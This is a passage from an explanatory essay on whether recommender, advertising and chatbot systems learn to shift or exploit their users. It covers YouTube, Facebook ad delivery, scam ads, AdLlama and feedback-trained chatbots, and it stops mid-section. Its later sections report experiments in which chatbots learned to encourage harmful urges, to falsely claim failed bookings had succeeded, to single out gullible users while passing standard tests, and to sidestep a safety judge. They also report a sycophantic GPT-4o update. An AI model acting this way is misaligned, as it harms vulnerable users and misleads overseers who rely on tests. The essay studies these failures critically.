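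In Dean and Morgenstern's model, people's tastes move towards recommended items they already like and away from those they dislike. A recommender can therefore do well with almost no skill. If it keeps showing a person one item they mildly like, their tastes move towards it, and the recommender's total loss compared with perfect recommendations stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs.

Evidence of narrowing in real systems is mixed. Jiang and colleagues mention an analysis of the film-rating site MovieLens by Nguyen and colleagues (2014), which found that both the recommendations and the films people engaged with became less varied over time. That fits the simulation, but people might also settle into favourite genres without recommendations. Jiang and colleagues also list several studies of online news that found evidence against such feedback loops.

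### What YouTube's researchers described

The most direct statement from inside a company comes from Minmin Chen, lead author of the paper on YouTube's reinforcement-learning recommender. According to The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019), Chen told a conference in February 2019 that "We can really lead the users toward a different state". The older system tended to recommend videos like those people had already watched, which eventually bored them. Google's researchers wondered whether steering people into other parts of YouTube would keep them watching longer. Chen said the new system had raised views across the site by nearly 1% and was already starting to change users' behaviour.

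A YouTube spokesman confirmed that the company used reinforcement learning but said it was meant to make recommendations more accurate by counteracting a bias towards popular videos. The technical paper by Chen and colleagues partly supports this, since most of it is about correcting biases in the log. But it also states the aim of maximising each user's long-term satisfaction, which the system measures by clicks and watch time.

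In Chen's remark, "state" is a technical term from reinforcement learning. In the paper, a user's state is a list of numbers that the system updates as the user watches videos. Somebody who watches a sailing video for the first time moves to a different state, whether or not she ever thinks about sailing again, so the remark doesn't necessarily admit to steering. The 2021 essay that quotes Russell makes a similar objection to his argument. Introducing people to a new channel may well lead them to click on its later videos, but the channel may simply suit tastes they already had.

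The reward gives better evidence of an incentive. It counted engagement with YouTube over the next 4 to 10 hours, so it favoured videos that led to more viewing later that evening, and influencing what somebody felt like watching was one way to achieve that. A change in taste that took a month to increase viewing would have added almost nothing to the reward in training. The team also compared versions of the system in live tests lasting several days, so their choice of version may have favoured somewhat slower effects. None of the reported tests measured whether the system changed what users wanted.

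Other companies report similar objectives and measurements, including LinkedIn for its notifications. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that Facebook has also begun to use reinforcement learning on its platform. Matveev and colleagues trained their music recommender to maximise reward over whole listening sessions. These reports show that recommenders with longer horizons are in use or under development, and that they can raise engagement. However, a system can also raise engagement by matching people's existing tastes more closely, without changing them.

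The *New York Times* article describes in detail one user, Caleb Cain, a liberal college dropout who began watching far-right videos after YouTube recommended a self-help video by a right-wing commentator in late 2014. He watched nearly 4,000 videos in 2016, more than twice as many as the year before, and came to share many of the commentators' views. In 2018 YouTube began recommending left-wing creators who used a similar style, and he eventually turned against the far right. His history strongly suggests that videos changed his politics both times. But it also includes more than 2,500 searches he made, and we can't tell from it what he would have watched with a different recommender.

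Larger studies give less support to the idea that YouTube draws ordinary viewers into extremism. *The YouTube Rabbit Hole Is Nuanced* (Ovide, 2022) reports that YouTube rarely suggested extreme videos to people who had shown little interest in them. This finding comes from a study by Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan, Jason Reifler and colleagues (Reason, 2022). The study appeared after YouTube had changed its algorithm in January 2019 to recommend fewer "borderline" videos, so it provides little evidence about the system Cain had used. It also tested for dramatic steering, so it would not have detected a recommender that gradually turned cooking fans into travel fans.

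Automated accounts can test the recommender separately from its users. In *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, Habib and Nithyanand (2025) created accounts that chose videos according to fixed emotional preferences. As the title states, the recommendations reinforced negative emotions. This is evidence that the recommender adapts to the user, which is one half of a feedback loop. The study could not test whether users' preferences also change in response to recommendations, because the accounts' preferences were fixed.

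### Field experiments on feeds

Researchers can test whether feeds influence people by changing what randomly chosen users see. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reviews experiments on Facebook and Instagram published in 2023. Nyhan and colleagues showed people less content from sources that shared their politics, and Guess and colleagues showed them fewer reshared posts. Neither change reduced polarised attitudes in surveys, which counts against the common belief that like-minded feeds are a major cause of polarisation.

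*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), by contrast, found that following progressive-minded creators increased young adults' political engagement and moved their policy attitudes to the left. Before the 2024 US elections, the researchers gave participants incentives to follow five video creators, whom an algorithm matched to each person's interests. Participants spent around 10% more time on social media than a control group. A separate group followed creators who almost never discussed politics, which helped separate the effect of the political content from that of the extra time.

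The two results are compatible, because removing some like-minded posts from people's existing feeds is a much weaker treatment than introducing them to new creators whom they keep watching. The second experiment also shows how a recommender could change attitudes without any incentive to do so. If it promoted engaging creators to increase viewing time, their politics could influence viewers as a side effect. That side effect alone would not be user tampering in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense, which requires the change in opinion itself to increase engagement.

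*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) assigned 9,386 US social media users to different ways of ranking posts during 2024. Four of the five new rankings aimed to reduce polarisation, for example by showing content that challenged political stereotypes, and the fifth added news. The paper reports that the rankings reduced polarisation without sacrificing engagement. If polarising people had greatly increased engagement, the new rankings should have lost some of it. This is evidence against a strong incentive to polarise people in particular, though a recommender could still benefit from changing their taste in music or their habits.

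All these experiments are limited because one user's outcome depends on what other users see, as *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out. A person with an altered feed still talks to friends with ordinary feeds, and creators go on making videos for the ordinary algorithm. If a platform changed everyone's feed, creators would adapt, and the total effect could be larger or smaller than the experiments measured. An independent experiment on X, which moved posts expressing partisan hostility up or down, may have been less affected because it changed the content directly. But the researchers had no access to X's algorithm, so they could only measure effects relative to the existing ranking.

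Measuring what people want is also difficult. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, observe that many people regret the time they spend on platforms, even though the platforms run many experiments to improve users' experience. They trace this to the assumption that what people do reveals what they want. For example, someone might watch short videos until two in the morning while wishing she had gone to bed. A recommender that learned to keep her up would have changed her behaviour but not her stated preferences. Higher engagement is therefore poor evidence that preferences have shifted.

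### Small effects and changing tastes

Sceptics can reply that the measured effects are too small to matter. If changing a feed for weeks barely moves people's attitudes, a recommender would gain little engagement by shifting them and would probably learn easier ways to raise it. Krueger and colleagues accept that a learner may never pursue an existing incentive if others outweigh it.

This reply has some force against dramatic stories about radicalisation, but companies' tests can detect much smaller effects than surveys can. If the 9,386 people in the ranking experiment had been split evenly between the five rankings and a control group, each group would have had about 1,560 members. The difference between two groups would then have a standard error of about 0.036 standard deviations, before adjusting for people's earlier answers, so the survey would often miss effects below about 0.07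 standard deviations. YouTube, by contrast, could detect a 0.07% increase in viewing time. An optimiser could therefore learn to exert an influence too small to show up in an attitude survey.

The field experiments also gave many people the same treatment, which the researchers had picked in advance. A recommender can choose a different treatment for each person and drop treatments that don't work. An average effect near zero might average out people who moved in opposite directions, and a personalised system could learn to tell them apart. The null results should therefore be read with caution, but they are not evidence that any system has learned to do this.

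Another reply is that tastes change anyway, as people grow older, make new friends and get tired of things. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of Facebook by Bakshy and colleagues (2015) in which users' own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers. Kasirzadeh and Evans agree that a recommender should follow changes in taste that happen independently of it. If someone becomes interested in politics on her own, a system that still relied on her old interests would serve her badly. Krueger and colleagues similarly want to remove the incentive to change people without giving systems a new incentive to keep them as they are.

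Neither reply settles whether a deployed recommender has learned to change its users. Kasirzadeh and Evans's criterion compares the actual policy with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Nobody can create that condition with real people. A company could come close by randomly assigning users to a recommender trained on immediate clicks or one trained on long-term engagement, then asking both groups what they want outside the app. Ordinary changes in taste would affect both groups alike, so a difference between them could be attributed to what the recommenders had learned to do. The field experiments described here varied what people saw or whom they followed, not the recommender's training objective.

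## What do advertising systems learn about whom to target?

Advertisers pay to change what people do, but the systems that place ads mostly learn who is likely to respond. The people most likely to buy something after seeing an ad would often have bought it anyway.

### Likely buyers and persuadable ones

Suppose a shoe shop can show an ad either to 1,000 regular customers or to 1,000 people who have never shopped there.

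| Audience | Click on the ad | Would buy without the ad | Buy after seeing the ad | Sales the ad causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular customers | 80 | 100 | 105 | 5 |
| Newcomers | 30 | 10 | 30 | 20 |

Marketers call the effect in the last column *uplift*, which is the difference between $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ for an ad. If the shop earns $20 per sale and pays $200 to advertise to either audience, it loses $100 on the regulars and gains $200 on the newcomers. But if the shop credited the ad with every purchase by someone who saw it, its report would show earnings of $2,100 from the regulars and $600 from the newcomers.

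Click logs lead advertising systems to target regular customers, because nobody can click on an ad they haven't seen and the logs are therefore enough to learn whom an ad will cause to click. But people can buy shoes without seeing an ad, so measuring how much an ad increases sales also requires records of similar people who did not see it, preferably because they were excluded at random. Gordon and colleagues' Facebook trials showed how large the errors can be without random exclusion.

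Uplift also takes more data to measure than the purchase rate. With 10,000 regulars who saw the ad, the shop's estimate of their 10.5% purchase rate would have a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. With another 10,000 who didn't see it, the standard error of the uplift would be about 0.4 points, nearly as large as the uplift. This noise helps explain how the simple decision tree described earlier could beat one built to estimate effects.

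### How an auction can exclude people

Facebook holds an auction whenever it has space to show someone an ad. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) quotes the company's explanation that the winner is the ad with the highest "total value", which combines the advertiser's bid, the estimated rate of response, and the ad's quality and relevance. The advertiser picks an objective, such as clicks, and Facebook shows the ad to people "likely to get you that optimization event". Facebook is describing predicting who will respond, not estimating uplift.

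In a simplified auction, an ad's score is the bid per click times the predicted chance of a click. Suppose an employer bids $1 per click for a job ad aimed at all adults, and the system predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. The ad then scores 2 cents per view for men and 1 cent for women. If the highest competing score is always 1.5 cents, the job ad wins only the auctions for men, so a twofold difference in predicted clicks excludes women completely. Competing bids vary in practice, so the real split would be less extreme.

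Prices can have a similar effect even if the system predicts nothing about the ad. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, a small budget will mostly buy views by men.

### The audit of job and housing ads

Ali and colleagues tested both explanations by buying over $8,500 of Facebook ads as ordinary customers. To isolate the effect of price, they ran the same ad to the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people reached on very low budgets and under 45% on high ones.

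The researchers then kept the budget fixed and changed the content. A bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was more than 75% male, and a cosmetics ad reached one that was more than 90% female, though neither ad specified a gender. The image had the largest effect on who saw the ad. When the researchers swapped the two images partway through, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often either group clicked.

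This suggested that Facebook's software was analyzing the images itself. To check, the researchers made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Among all US users, ads with invisible "masculine" pictures still reached audiences that were about 60% male, compared with about 45% for invisible "feminine" ones. Viewers couldn't tell the pictures apart, so they could not have caused this difference.

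Race was harder to measure because Facebook doesn't report it. The researchers used North Carolina voter records, which list race, to build an audience of white voters from some regions and Black voters from others. Facebook does report where people saw an ad, so the region indicated their race. For housing ads, the researchers repeated the test with the regions reversed, in case people in different places wanted different homes.

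Ali and colleagues advertised eleven kinds of job at the same time, targeting the same audience with the same budget. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw ads for lumber jobs were 90% male and 72% white, those who saw ads for supermarket cashiers were 85% female, and those who saw ads for taxi drivers were 75% Black. The audience for housing ads ranged from 51% to over 72% Black, depending on the property. The ads faced the same competitors, so competition alone can't explain why their audiences differed. Ali and colleagues say their results describe their own ads, which ran for a day or less and were optimised for clicks. An employer who optimised for completed applications might see a different pattern.

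In 2019 Facebook settled several lawsuits by removing age, gender and ZIP code targeting from housing, job and credit ads. Ali and colleagues point out that this doesn't change how ads are delivered, and that broader audiences give the delivery system more people to choose among. A June 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice addressed delivery directly. Meta (formerly Facebook) agreed to build a system that would bring the mix of people who see a housing ad, by sex and estimated race, closer to the mix of people eligible to see it.

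The skew in the job ads was largely learned, since it came from predictions that no advertiser had requested. But Facebook's designers chose to let those predictions determine who saw a job ad, and Ali and colleagues note that the company could have turned off optimisation for such ads. Once the audit was public, leaving the skew in place meant tolerating it. The skew may also sustain itself, because women who never see an ad for lumber work can't click on it.

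### Scam advertisements

Predicting clicks causes a different problem when the person who clicks is being deceived. *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*, a November 2025 Reuters story reprinted by Gulf Times, describes internal Meta documents written between 2021 and 2025. According to the documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's personalisation system selects ads to match people's interests. In a log of clicks, somebody who has fallen for a fake investment scheme looks much like somebody who is interested in investing. Reuters gave no figure for how many more scam ads such people see.

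Meta's platforms showed users an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, according to one document, and earned about $7 billion a year from them, according to another. Meta banned advertisers only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Suspected advertisers below that threshold had to pay more to win auctions, which Meta called "penalty bids". Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

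Penalty bids could concentrate scam ads on the people most likely to click on them. Suppose a scammer bids $2 per click, and the system predicts a 3% chance of a click from people who have clicked on scams before and a 1% chance from everyone else. The ad is worth 6 cents per view in the first group and 2 cents in the second, so it beats competitors offering 1.5 cents in both. If a penalty halves those values to 3 cents and 1 cent, the ad reaches fewer people, but all of them have clicked on scams before. Reuters did not report whether this happened.

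Stone said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". Meta had internally estimated that scams and other banned ads would bring in 10.1% of revenue in 2024. Stone called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025.

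Meta's ad system appears to have learned to show more scams to people who click on them, since nothing in Reuters' account suggests that anyone at Meta asked for this. Meta does, however, appear to have tolerated the volume of scam ads. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was limited to actions that would cost no more than 0.15% of revenue, though Stone said this was not a hard limit.

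A second investigation, on the Pulitzer Prizes' page for *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, gives stronger evidence of tolerance. In the second half of 2024, Meta's staff cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of the company's Chinese advertising revenue. Meta then disbanded the team that had made the cuts, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Stone replied that the team was always meant to be temporary and that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide.

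### A model trained to write ads that get clicks

Meta has also used click records to train AdLlama, a language model that writes ads. An advertiser types some text, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser decides which to use. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) explains how Meta trained the model.

Many advertisers had already tested several human-written texts with the same image and target audience. Jiang and colleagues turned these tests into about 7 million pairs of texts and marked the one with the higher click rate in each. They fitted a reward model to the pairs, then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to write text that scored well on it. The reward model picked the better of two unseen texts only about 57% of the time. When training went on too long, the ads became repetitive or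 irrelevant, which they attribute to over-optimisation. They used a second reward model and some human ratings to choose an earlier version of the language model.

The pairs may also have been confounded. Meta's tool adjusted which text to show while an ad was running, so two texts with the same target audience may have reached different people. The live trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning advertisers to AdLlama or to a model trained to imitate selected ads. It ran for ten weeks from February to April 2024 and covered 34,849 US advertisers and about 640,000 versions of their ads.

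AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% of views to 3.3%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, so some of the improvement may have come from the delivery system having more texts to choose from rather than from better writing.

The system was designed to steer people towards clicking. It learned in training which wording drew clicks, and advertisers approved the results. Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal, and they report no effect on purchases or on the accuracy of the ads. An ad that exaggerates a product could therefore earn a high reward even if it disappointed everyone who clicked.

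### Training on simulated customers and voters

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether rewarding a model for winning people over makes it less truthful. It used two open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters, who read two messages at a time and chose one.

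The simpler of the two training methods taught each model to imitate the messages that most characters preferred. The second method, whose results are in the table, also taught it to predict the characters' comments. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for misrepresentation and for figures that were not in the source.

| Task and model | Choices won against the untrained model | Problem | Before training | After training |
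|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Added figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Added figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Added figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Added figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. In one post, it raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. Both models also used populist language more often in campaign speeches.

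Some of the changes are very small. Each test used 1,024 messages, so the increase for Llama's sales pitches is about three pitches, which is less than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model. The increase for Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is much clearer. The check for added figures is crude because it counts any number that isn't in the source, even a correct one. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with characters described only by facts such as age, education and income. Misrepresentation and populist language rose again on average, but added figures in campaign speeches did not.

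The simulated customers predicted one human preference well. When 38 people compared pitches for 49 products, they preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%, almost the same share as in the simulation. But misrepresentation had risen by only 0.3 percentage points, far too little to explain a six-point advantage. People must have preferred the new pitches mostly for other reasons, such as style, and the extra false claims were largely a side effect.

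Researchers can thus use a simulated audience to learn what a reward encourages, and can repeat an experiment cheaply without deceiving anybody. They can learn much less from it about how far deception would go in a real market. El and Zou's simulated customers saw only the pitches, so a false claim could never lose a sale, whereas a real customer can return a case that turns out not to be silicone and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrications. They also point out that if people start using AI agents to shop for them, simulated customers will resemble real ones more closely.

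The models in this experiment were explicitly instructed to be faithful, so their false claims were learned. A company that saw such results and deployed the model anyway would be tolerating the false claims.

### Why Google showed fewer ads

Considering long-term effects can also make a company more restrained about showing ads. People who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, an effect Google's researchers call *ads blindness*. Suppose a page with four ads gets ten clicks per 100 searches, and a page with two gets seven. A short test favours four ads. But if the extra ads are poor and users gradually become 40% less likely to click, the page with four ads eventually gets only six clicks.

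Measuring this is difficult because the number of ads on the page affects clicks much more than learning does. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe a solution. Google showed two groups of users different ads for several months, then gave both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the users had learned earlier. To get results sooner, the researchers also picked a fresh group each day to see the new ads and compared it with the group that had been seeing them for months. Users' willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly following

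$$L(t) = L_{\infty}\,(1 - e^{-kt}),$$

where $L(t)$ is the change after time $t$, $L_{\infty}$ is the eventual change, and $k$ is the speed of learning.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that people's willingness to click on ads changed with the quality of the ads they had previously seen or clicked, including the pages the ads led to. Good ads made people more willing to click. The researchers built a model that predicts the long-run effect from short-run measurements, so Google didn't need a three-month study for every decision. In 2011 Google changed its auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues,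 2019) describes similar experiments at LinkedIn, where revenue and engagement often conflict.

Google's staff deliberately limited its ads after measuring how users changed and building a model of this that they could interpret. Google's incentive resembles the one behind user tampering, because it benefits if today's ads make people more willing to click tomorrow. In this case, showing people fewer and better ads was the profitable way to change them, because users noticed poor quality and reacted to it. Google's model would not penalize an ad that deceived people without their ever finding out, since that ad would cause no blindness.

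## What do chatbots learn from their users' approval?

Chatbot companies record which replies users mark with a thumbs-up or a heart, whether users carry on talking, and whether they come back the next day, much as advertisers log clicks. A company can use these records to train a chatbot to give more of the kinds of replies that people liked. In experiments with simulated users, such training taught chatbots to deceive people and encourage dangerous habits. In deployed chatbots it appears to have contributed to flattery and gushing farewells, but the evidence that it has caused worse harm is much weaker.

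### How a reaction becomes a reward

Paid annotators usually follow written guidelines to compare two answers to the same question. A user normally sees only one reply and doesn't react to it, so the log contains no comparisons and overrepresents people who like to react. Users know better than any annotator what they wanted from a conversation, but they may want to hear something untrue, and they often can't tell whether the chatbot has done what it claims.

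Companies can also learn from reactions that users didn't intend as ratings. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) rewarded chatbots when users responded with laughter or positive emotion, which tended to accompany upvotes. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, mentions other possible signals, such as whether the user continues the conversation or returns the next day. These signals cover many more conversations than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do, but they are harder to interpret. For example, a user may keep sending messages because she is enjoying herself or because she still hasn't had an answer.

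Users also reveal a lot about themselves to a chatbot, while annotators are usually anonymous. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a chatbot trained on users' reactions can therefore learn different tactics for different people, whereas tactics for annotators have to work on annotators in general. They focus mainly on *gameable feedback*, which a chatbot can make positive by harming or misleading the person who gives it.

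### Four simulated settings

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round of training, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then applied Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, a training method that makes thumbs-up replies more likely and thumbs-down replies less likely. This method doesn't need pairs of answers to the same message. The retrained chatbot produced the conversations for the next round, so it could build on what users had rewarded before.

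| Setting | Simulated users | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wanted to give in to a harmful urge, and liked replies that supported it | To encourage the urge, including drug use, theft and violence |
| Booking | Wanted a ticket, room or table, but could not see that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, discourage the booking, or carry on as if nothing had gone wrong |
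| Advice | Were unsure whether to try something risky, and had a good experience if they did | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asked questions that revealed their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original chatbot behaved acceptably in nearly all of these conversations, apart from some in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although new behaviour could arise only through random variation in the chatbot's replies. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicine from work to buy more lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory.

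Three models from Google's Gemma-2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. Training over conversations of up to ten turns did not make the models more harmful than training over one or two. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, so their results do not show whether training over longer conversations makes manipulation more likely.

### Singling out 2% of users

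Many people with an addiction would disapprove of a chatbot that encouraged it. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which most users preferred sound advice. Each user came with a short profile, like the notes a chatbot with a memory feature might keep. Gameable users' profiles described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

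Some invented ratings show why rarity offers so little protection. Suppose gameable users give encouragement a 9 and sound advice a 4, while other users give them a 2 and an 8. Encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by about 5.8 points. Encouraging only the gameable 2% would raise it by 0.1, and no other user's rating would fall. More generally, let $q$ be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything the chatbot has seen of that user. If encouragement gains $G$ points with gameable users and loses $L$ with others, it pays when

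$$qG > (1-q)L, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

With these ratings, the threshold is 6/11, or about 55%. A clear enough clue can raise $q$ above the threshold no matter how rare gameable users are.

Training on extreme ratings can also give a small group extra weight. Among 1,600 conversations, 32 (2%) would be with gameable users. If the researchers ranked all the conversations together, the bottom sixteenth, used as negative examples, would contain 100. If the chatbot gave everyone sound advice, the 32 gameable users would be disappointed and would supply about a third of those examples. The same could happen if real users rate a reply only when they feel strongly about it.

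The chatbot can also learn to target users by a clue unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to target people who liked red. It learned this faster than it had learned to target people described as gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, the opening messages gave no clue, so the chatbot had to infer the kind of user from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

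The change mostly did not show up on standard tests. Two of these tests measure *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them at the expense of the truth. In one, the chatbot answers quiz questions that come with the user's own guess, and in the other it comments on a poem, argument or solution that the user claims to like or to have written. A third test counts toxic completions of unfinished sentences. Chatbots trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model, and the one trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. None of the tests included the kind of user who triggered the harmful behaviour. Even a test on a realistic mixture of users would have found at most two more harmful conversations per hundred.

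The researchers also asked a chatbot trained with users of whom 10% were gameable to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In a conversation with a man trying to stay off methamphetamine, it wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". This looks like intent in the sense used by Carroll and colleagues in their survey of manipulation. However, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to keep searching for deeper motives, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its reply.

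### Safety data and a judge

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. The chatbots scored better on the standard tests, however, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was under control.

The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a plain question about harm, a list of principles, and a five-point scale with removal above 2. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. The judge often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every case.

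In the booking setting, the judge stopped the chatbot from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to travel. This happened even though the judge was shown the failed booking and explicitly instructed that hiding errors from the user was deceptive. Discouraging a booking is harder to recognise as deception than falsely confirming one, and users would be less likely to discover it later.

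The therapy setting went wrong in a different way. The judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained, because users still gave higher ratings to replies that indulged them. A reply that only mildly indulges an addiction may be acceptable by itself, but if users consistently prefer the more indulgent of the acceptable replies, each round can move the chatbot a little further towards indulgence.

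### Were the users too artificial?

One objection is that the researchers' setup produced the result. Their instructions to the simulated users largely determined what those users rewarded, the booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting a harmful choice always led to a good experience. Chen's simulated matchmaking customers were also easier to win over than real ones. Approval was the only reward in the main experiments, whereas companies combine users' reactions with other rewards.

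Williams and colleagues agree that parts of their settings are unrealistic. They argue that the experiments were meant to show that harmful behaviour can emerge, not how common it is, and that a small minority of gameable users would be enough for it to emerge. This answers the complaint that most people are more sensible than the simulated users well, but it is a less convincing defence of how consistent the simulated feedback is. Real users in a vulnerable state might reward encouragement one day and resent it the next, which would make a rare pattern harder to learn, although companies have far more conversations to learn it from.

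The paper also cites a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on annotators' judgements led models to mislead real people in lower-stakes tasks. That supports the general mechanism, but it doesn't establish whether users approve of replies that harm them, or whether companies' models learn from that approval in training. Evidence from deployed chatbots bears on both questions.

### Hearts and farewells at Meta

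Han and colleagues trained a chatbot on the heart, or "Love", reactions that people can give to replies from Meta AI. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. The team chose hearts partly because they were correlated with continued use. New users who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point higher share of the replies they received on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up. Enthusiastic users may both give more hearts and come back more often, so these correlations don't show that pleasing people makes them return.

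The team fitted a reward model to a million replies, a tenth of which had hearts, and used it to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Helpfulness and safety, as judged by annotators, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in training. Hearts had a weight of zero in the baseline version, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one. In a live test with at least a million user messages per version, the moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive version 28% more. The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies.

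The trained chatbots were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Their gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. They also said goodbye too often. In Meta's log, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often say it to end a pleasant conversation. The baseline used "bye" in 0.72% of its replies, the moderate version in 2.0% and the aggressive version in 2.8%. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had typed gibberish. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

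A chatbot rewarded for continued conversation would presumably have learned the opposite habit. So the human tendency a chatbot exploits depends heavily on which user reaction the company chooses as the reward.

The paper says that training largely maintained helpfulness and safety, but average helpfulness scores fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, and safety scores fell too. The reward model for hearts tended to give lower scores to justified refusals and was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. Adding hearts to the reward therefore favoured warmth but not accuracy. The live test counted hearts and did not measure whether the chatbot had misled anyone or changed what people wanted.

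### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that users' feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

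Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

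The user trial was unlikely to catch this problem. If training teaches a model to win approval by flattery, the flattery will look like an improvement in a trial that measures approval. OpenAI noticed within days because the new model flattered people widely and openly. A model that behaved badly with only 2% of users, as in the therapy experiment, could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

OpenAI trained a widely used chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the chatbot became more sycophantic. This is only moderate evidence that the ratings were responsible, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a comparison with the same update trained without the new reward based on those ratings.

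### Ratings of disempowering conversations

Anthropic's records show more directly what real people approve of. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could leave people with false beliefs, replace their own value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. For example, Claude might confirm that a user's relatives were spying on her, declare her partner "toxic", or write a break-up message that she sent unchanged. They call this *disempowerment potential* because a single conversation rarely reveals what a person values or does afterwards.

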